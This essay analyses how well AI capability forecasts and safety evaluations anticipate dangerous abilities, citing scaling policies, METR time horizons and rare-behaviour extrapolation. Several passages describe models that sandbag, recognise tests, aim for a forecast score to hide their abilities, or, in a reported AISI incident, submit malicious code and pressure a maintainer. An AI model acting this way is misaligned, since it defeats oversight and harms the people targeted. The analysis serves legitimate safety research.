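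In one language model, attention patterns that track syntax formed before the model improved on a grammar test. In other experiments, circuits for recalling facts formed before factual knowledge improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which describes both results, notes that nearly all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism and then searched saved checkpoints for early signs of it.

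In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe, an independent researcher, tried to predict when models would gain an ability. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The warning sign was a head starting to attend to the previous token, which is the first half of the induction circuit. This happened a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run, before the model could copy repeated sequences, and its timing predicted almost perfectly the order in which the 30 models gained that ability. A threshold on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

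Howe then tested the rule on new runs without changing it further. It predicted when the ability would emerge, within a 300-step window, in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in six runs where the ability could not form.

For a harder test of the rule, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models on it that could not learn induction. The rule raised a false alarm for all ten. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed the false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. The fixed delay of 975 steps also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. A delay proportional to the step at which the alarm occurs worked better. Under that rule, if the alarm occurs at step 5,000, the ability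 should arrive at around step 5,950.

Results from public language models are encouraging but much less complete. In checkpoints from Pythia and from two generations of OLMo, another public family, the previous-token head always formed before the copying ability. The OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens had the head but not the ability, which had appeared by the checkpoint at 21 billion. These results confirm only the order of events. All five Pythia runs that Howe examined gained the ability at about the same point, so Howe could not use them to test whether the method predicts differences between runs.

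The method also depends on knowing which part of the circuit forms first. Researchers have known this for induction since 2022, but more complex abilities may draw on many circuits that nobody has identified. For now, internal measures are most useful alongside frequent testing. A warning gives the developer a reason to look harder, but the lack of one is little evidence about abilities the measures were not built to detect.

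## What safety evaluations cover, and the gaps between them

Developers can so far use internal measures to anticipate only a few simple abilities, so they rely mostly on safety evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Each evaluation covers one model and a limited set of inputs. Developers extrapolate from that model to the stronger one they train next, and from the inputs they tested to the far larger number that users will send.

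### How far one result reaches

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of hacking ability and considers any score above 70 dangerous. The current model scores 40. Its safety margin, the distance between its score and the danger threshold, is 30 points.

Developers often measure further progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from half the arithmetic counts as a doubling. If each doubling adds at most 10 points, the score cannot pass 70 within three doublings. If a doubling can add 30 points, only one is safe. In general, the safe number of doublings is

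$$n = \frac{D - s}{L}$$

where *D* is the danger level, *s* is the measured score and *L* is the most that one doubling can add. *L* is a Lipschitz bound, and, as with the bridge, the tests themselves can't supply it.

### From compute intervals to a calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in 2023, includes a log of its earlier rules. The October 2024 version called for a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training stages and tools. The earlier time limit was three months. The original policy specified a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and the dangerous level.

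A fourfold increase is two doublings, so with a 30-point margin, the interval is safe if each doubling adds at most 15 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, which lowers the limit to about 11.6 points per doubling. Fixed intervals like these protect people only if the actual rate stays within the limit for that interval.

In the October 2024 entry on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold buffer and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The company relied on rough predictions instead, but said it might need quantitative ones later. It considered the risk minimal at a time when "capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", which is an unusually explicit statement of the smoothness assumption.

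Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These deadlines apply only to publication, so Anthropic can test more often.

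The new triggers can catch a gain from any source, including one that barely changes measured compute, but they depend on the company's judgment of what is "significant". A calendar interval also covers more progress when progress speeds up. The policy illustrates a doubling of pace with effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold. Over six months, that is about 3.2 doublings instead of 1.6. At 10 points per doubling, the model that scored 40 would reach 56 at the normal pace and 72 at the faster one, so the same six-month interval would no longer be safe.

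Other companies made similar assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the early policies in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, like Anthropic's first policy, explicitly discussed a buffer between warning signs and danger, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relied on one implicitly.

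Any such rule also needs a test that can still detect improvement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, found that models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests, scoring too close to the top for the tests to distinguish stronger models. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A survey may be the best evidence available, but it is hard to use one to measure how far models are from a danger level, let alone how quickly they are approaching it.

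A later disagreement concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, this threshold is crossed if, among other things, the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A developer can evidently be near or past a threshold for months before everyone with access to the data agrees.

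### Tests for precursors

A developer can test for a precursor instead of estimating a slope. A precursor is an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. A model that can't find a known flaw in a short program probably can't break into a bank's network, so a developer might continue training until its models start finding such flaws.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that testing for precursors to a dangerous ability works only if the precursors exist, evaluators can measure them, and they appear long enough before the dangerous ability. They describe two ways it fails. If the gap is shorter than the interval between tests, the precursor and the dangerous ability both arrive before the next test. If a single change, such as a training breakthrough or a better way to use existing models, produces both at once, there is no gap. More frequent testing solves the first problem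 but not the second.

They call these assumptions unjustifiable, which seems too strong as a general claim. One component of the circuit that Howe tracked formed well before the ability to copy, and Neubig's models learned simple skills in a fairly stable order. But researchers found both patterns in basic tasks whose parts they understood. Nobody has similar evidence for running a cyberattack, so a precursor test for that ability depends largely on human intuitions about which parts are hard.

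### Filling in the steps

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, proposes keeping the steps in ability between tested models small. It concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and focuses on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. After a large jump in ability, a model might suddenly be good at sandbagging, and methods that revealed its predecessors' abilities might stop working.

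Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular intervals of general ability, measured for example by effective compute. If a new design makes a model much better than expected for its compute, the developer would also test versions with less training or less computation when they run. Evaluators could then look for an unexplained drop or plateau in the scores. For example, if successively larger models score 20, 30, 40 and then 31 on a hacking test, the drop should be investigated.

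The proposal works only if the relevant abilities scale predictably, the scaling laws are accurate, and the models in the series differ only in size and compute. The last condition is difficult to meet because, in Kaplan's figures, reinforcement learning raised ability sharply with almost no change in pretraining loss. Reducing a finished model's computation is an easy way to produce weaker versions, but they share its parameters and therefore any tendency to sandbag. If the ability appears in a true jump, no series of models contains an intermediate case.

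### When "test, then stop" works

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out conditions under which testing would prevent disaster. He considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being useful. The system runs inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger enclosure around both. A weak system can't reach the button, so it does its work, while one that is becoming dangerous breaks out of the inner enclosure and switches itself off.

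Conitzer represents a system's abilities as a list of numbers, one for each ability. His Assumption 1 states that for every dangerous list there is a warning level, lower in every number, for which four conditions hold:

- (a) Any system at or above the warning level can break out of the inner enclosure.
- (b) Before building the dangerous system, people will try one between the warning level and the danger, and will finish evaluating it before trying anything stronger.
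- (c) That intermediate system will immediately break out and press the button.
- (d) People will then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If all four hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous system. By (b), anyone who would create one first tries a weaker system above the warning level. By (a) and (c), that system shuts itself down, and by (d) those people then stop before building the dangerous one.

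The argument also applies without the button. With "fail a safety test" in place of "break out", its conditions describe the usual plan of testing each model and stopping when one looks dangerous. For this plan to work, the test must detect capabilities too weak to be dangerous, some model must have those capabilities but not dangerous ones, its test results must reveal them, and people must respond.

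Condition (b) is a smoothness assumption, which Conitzer describes as the need to avoid large instantaneous jumps. Suppose a system that scores 80 for hacking and 40 for persuasion is dangerous, and the warning level is 60 and 30. Testing a system at 70 and 35 satisfies the condition. A developer who goes straight from a system at 50 and 25 to one at 80 and 40 doesn't satisfy it, even if they test both thoroughly. Testing a system at 70 and 45 doesn't satisfy it either, because the tested system must score below the dangerous one in both abilities. The condition is therefore harder to meet when models have uneven abilities.

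The other conditions are also hard to meet. Condition (a) requires people to anticipate every dangerous ability, including ones that no human has. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that people miss. Condition (c) fails if the model has other goals or hides its abilities. A developer can make condition (b) more likely to hold by taking smaller steps, but can't confirm that it holds before the next model exists.

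Condition (d) probably has the weakest support at present. Under its older policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and says it would strongly consider pausing in others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That seems right, but it also means acknowledging that competition can override a plan to stop.

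Some evidence points the other way. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). This suggests that a leading developer will make a substantial sacrifice for safety. However, condition (d) is stricter. It requires people to stop creating stronger systems, while a company that pauses general release can keep training them and using them internally. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before anyone outside the company has access to it.

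### Gains without a new model

A model's usable abilities can also increase after the test, even without further training, if people improve their elicitation (the prompting, tools or further training used to bring out what a model can do). In one of Barnett and Thiergart's examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common type of memory error, in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, software that organises its work and gives it tools. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

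In the hacking example, suppose better scaffolding raises the model's real score from 40 to 60, which cuts the margin from 30 points to 10. If the score rises 10 points per doubling of compute, the developer can now safely make only one more doubling instead of three. If it rises 30 points per doubling, the developer can safely make only a third of a doubling instead of one. The scaffolding gain doesn't register as an increase in compute unless the developer defines effective compute broadly enough to include such improvements. Anthropic's six-month limit on accumulated enhancements addressed this problem, but only for gains that arrive gradually.

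A model that passes a capability test has at least the ability tested, but a model that fails may have it too. Balesni and colleagues ask evaluators either to get close to the model's best possible performance or to use past improvements in elicitation to estimate how far short they are. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers, although it thought it unlikely that they had substantially underestimated the model's abilities.

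GPT-4 Turbo is obsolete, and the size of its gain may not be typical of current models. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that developers will increasingly train models to use tools, which would make scaffolding less important, but call this prediction very uncertain.

To assess misuse risk, evaluators need to elicit at least as much capability from a model as attackers could, but they don't need to find its absolute limit. They have some advantages over attackers, such as access to versions without safety training, but they lose those advantages if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. For a misaligned system acting on its own, eliciting more than any human attacker could might still not be enough, because the system may use abilities that no human managed to elicit.

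### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even if the model and its tools stay fixed, a tiny chance of failure on each query matters, because an evaluation may use a thousand queries while users of a popular model send billions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. They start with a query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth attempt, so *p* is more informative than a single refusal. They then forecast *Q*(*n*), the value of *p* that, on average, one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest *p* a developer should expect among *n* queries.

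The method first converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and converting that score back into a probability gives a power law:

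$$-\ln Q(n) = K\,n^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad K = e^{b/a}$$

Suppose −ln *Q* is 8 at 100 queries and 4 at 1,000. It then halves with every tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln *Q* | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst query's chance of a bad answer | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 37% |

A developer that asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no bad answers. Yet the extrapolation predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a bad answer more than a third of the time.

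Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than sampling many answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer overconfident.

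A more realistic trial sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce an answer containing that word more than half the time. It also forecast fairly well which of an application developer's instructions would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option. That test used multiple-choice questions, though, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

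The method also makes a smoothness assumption, that the straight line continues among queries too rare to appear in the test. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maximums, gives some reason to expect the line to continue, but not for every distribution. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model behave completely differently. A sample of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss it, so the ten highest scores would contain no trace of it. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

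They also assume that queries in testing and use come from the same distribution. But attackers adapt to a model's refusals, and users find new purposes for a model once they learn what it can do, so a gain in ability can change the queries as well as the answers. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest probabilities after release, which would reveal some of these changes and shorten each extrapolation.

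Finding examples of rare behaviour to study still takes a lot of computation. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic transcripts in which a model shows a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline that samples the model until enough genuine examples appear and then trains a copy on them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million transcripts, this baseline needs about a million samples for each example.

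### Models that recognise tests

More queries won't help if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it detects 90% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. If it detects all of them, they will measure zero however many tests they run. The formula from Jones and colleagues would carry this error into its extrapolations.

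In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep meeting its standard for risks from misaligned systems, because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

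In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, so believing that nobody could be hurt probably doesn't fully explain its behaviour, unless it disbelieved what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone can't show whether they had become safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

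A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These cases show that behaviour that seems harmless in a simulation can cause harm when the systems turn out to be real. They don't show that models detect tests by themselves, because the false belief came from the evaluators. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious, so such cases appear to be rare.

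If a model can recognise a test, it may behave differently in deployment, and comparing inputs can't measure that gap. A real company's network and a copy built for a test may differ only in a few file names, so they would be close by any ordinary measure of distance. But if the model can tell from those names which network it is in, it can behave completely differently in each. Making tests more realistic removes the clues that evaluators know about, but a more capable model may notice others.

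Evaluators have a partial remedy for hidden abilities. Balesni and colleagues describe training the model on examples of excellent performance on very similar tasks, which should make it hard for the model to keep hiding its ability. The examples must be at least as good as the model's best work, so the method doesn't work for a kind of attack that no human has invented. It also doesn't reveal what the model would do outside a test.

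A developer who watches for unexplained drops in scores would catch a model that sandbags clumsily, but a model that knew the developer's forecast could aim for the predicted score. In the hacking example, it would aim for 50 after the next doubling, regardless of its real ability.

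## Trends over calendar time and their breaks

Nobody has a theoretical limit on how much models can improve between two safety tests, so forecasters estimate the pace from past progress. They plot ability against calendar time, fit a line and extend it, which assumes the slope will stay roughly the same. A trend break, a lasting change in the slope, makes these forecasts wrong even if ability never jumps. Several measures of AI progress appear to have broken trend since 2024, and outsiders usually found out many months later.

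### How the two main measures work

METR's time horizon ranks tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. METR gives a model a large set of software and research tasks, records its successes, and fits an S-shaped curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that models' 80% horizon was roughly one-fifth as long as their 50% horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon should therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, about 20% of five-hour tasks.

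METR's time horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the others. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings. The interval includes the 293 minutes that Lewis quotes. *How to game the METR plot* adds that, with only 14 tasks in the most relevant range of lengths, one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of those 14 tasks were hacking puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which developers train their models to do anyway.

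The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use human times. It infers how hard a test is from which models do well on it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematical ability, in which model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is *b*, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program chooses all these values together to fit the results as closely as possible. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, so models that share no benchmark can still get comparable scores if enough other models link the benchmarks.

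### From seven months to less than four

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and it raised the possibility of a faster pace from 2024. METR's January 2026 figures make the speed-up look larger. The pace depends on which models the fit includes:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
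| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models from before 2023, the last column uses the old estimates. Later starting points give shorter doubling times, as they would if progress had sped up. But changing the tasks also made the slope between GPT-4 and GPT-5 steeper, because the new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

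*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports using METR's data to study the pace of progress, but if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time could be wrong too.

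*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is even faster than the seven-month trend. One participant noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons no longer rose together, so the pace may now also depend on how reliable the model has to be.

METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that they are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff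 considered none of the designs useful.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast in early 2026 that shows how a change in a trend's slope can cause forecasting errors. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she recounts that Opus 4.5, the best model measured at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she suspected that the recent pace might be faster and raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Only a month after the forecast, she wrote in the same post that her predictions for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

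Claude Opus 4.6 had by then reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, though *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* warns that this number is probably noisy. That was half of Cotra's year-end figure, but it came early. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and if the time horizon had doubled every 196 days from Opus 4.5, models would not have reached 12 hours until about July.

Cotra knew that the slope might have changed and still adjusted too little. Starting from five hours, a year of progress leads to about 18 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, 35 hours if it is 131 days, and 86 hours if it is 89 days. All three rates come from METR's January data and differ only in how much of the past they include.

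### Straight, broken and curved lines

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by comparing eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, a line with a single bend, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and several curves that get steeper over time. The steepest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models, used it to predict later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. This is a better test than how closely each curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

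The pair of lines did best on three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index). Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning ones. But several of the steepening curves did almost as well. A broken line and a steepening curve can look alike up to the present but lead to very different forecasts, because the line's slope stays constant after the bend while the curve's keeps rising.

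The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model gets only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have recently trained for. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the same kind of results into human working time and finds that one curve fits well from June 2023 to February 2026, though a language model estimated the human times.

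The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. A safety argument about persuasion, for instance, can't simply assume that persuasion improves at the same pace as coding.

### Whether ten times longer is ten times harder

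Time horizon estimates are based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption and estimates how difficulty rises with task length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

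A modest gain in ability could have produced the burst of progress in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a time horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the following February, had one of about 60. The horizon doubled roughly every 86 days, but much of the increase was over a range of task lengths in which longer tasks are hardly any harder.

The next stretch is more informative because it lies entirely outside the flat region. In the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days, which is still much faster than the original 196 days. These comparisons use a few noisy estimates, but they suggest that METR's unit exaggerated the burst and explains only part of the faster pace.

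The ECI avoids this problem because it doesn't use human times. It also accelerated in 2024, which is some reassurance. But the two measures aren't fully independent, since both rely on tasks with clear answers and on many of the same models. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), who reanalysed Anthropic's scores, suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that indices like the ECI may also tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

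Naam (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that one can infer little about real work from horizons on benchmark tasks. He compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

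Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job a model can be given, but a weaker reason to dismiss the acceleration. Real work contains vague instructions and missing context, so progress there may lag behind progress on tidy tasks. But some dangerous tasks are tidy. For example, an attacker looking for an exploitable flaw in software can usually check whether they have found one.

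### The bend in OpenAI's loss

The sharpest recent break is in pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures, meeting in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

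The ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. There are so few models after the bend that each one has a large influence on the second line.

AI systems that help with research could have caused the change. They would let a company test more ideas for pretraining, and each improvement could make the next system more helpful. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, however. This help should build up over months, so one would expect loss to curve downwards gradually instead of turning in a single month. OpenAI's staff also seem to have increased their use of AI considerably after the bend. dprkay reads a company graph as showing that AI spending by the researchers who used it most doubled between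 10 July and 15 August.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that people had made in the meantime, and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. Such a reserve is called an overhang. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened but considers it the default explanation that others have to beat.

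Anthropic's loss curve provides some support for gw. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. An unusually slow period makes later progress look like a sharper acceleration. But the possible speed-up at Anthropic suggests that OpenAI's backlog may not fully explain the acceleration.

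Measurement could also be partly responsible. A change in tokenization would affect average loss, as Mowshowitz noted, and a model trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's would score better on this test without improving as much elsewhere. Neither easily explains a series of models that keeps improving after the bend, since a single change in measurement would normally shift the curve once without changing its slope.

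For now, the delayed work seems the best explanation for why the bend was so sudden, and AI assistance may have contributed to the steep slope afterwards. The fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up its backlog if the delayed work is driving it, but continue or speed up if growing AI assistance is. Cotra and Denain had less than a year of data after the bend when they fitted their lines, which is too little to distinguish the two.

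### Why the capability indices did not bend with it

If loss even roughly reflects ability, a sevenfold acceleration in one should show up in the other. But neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break at the corresponding time. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation on 5 December 2026 in the note "Possible explanation for trend-break discrepancies".

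Their idea, as Techkoll summarises it, is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of thought. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. At OpenAI, the balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of output tokens has changed over time. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure the combined result.

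Suppose that in one year better use of output tokens adds 12 points to an index and better pretraining adds 3, and that the next year they add 5 and 10. The index rises by 15 points both years, so its trend shows no break, even though the contribution from pretraining has more than tripled. The trend in pretraining loss would show a large break.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. The hypothesis fits Kaplan's figures for o1 and o3 well, since both gained many points at almost constant loss. It doesn't explain why one contribution slowed at about the time the other sped up. The timing might be a coincidence, or the indices may be too noisy to show a moderate break so soon.

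### One acceleration at Anthropic, or two in the industry

Anthropic's capability scores seem to have broken from their earlier trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what METR staff found during eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

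Other ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

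The cause is more uncertain than the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, has a simpler explanation, set out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024. If reasoning models had doubled the pace of the whole industry in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, progress should now be about four times as fast as it used to be. It isn't. What happened, on this view, is that OpenAI's pace doubled once in 2024 and Anthropic's doubled once in late 2025. Both could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement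 learning, which reached Anthropic later.

Epoch AI publishes ECI scores for individual models, and the scores up to December 2025 allow a rough check of the first half of this argument:

| Models | Period | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | March 2022 to May 2024 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 14.0 | 23 |
| o1 to GPT-5.2 | December 2024 to December 2025 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
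| Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | July 2023 to June 2024 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2024 to November 2025 | 19.9 | 13.9 |

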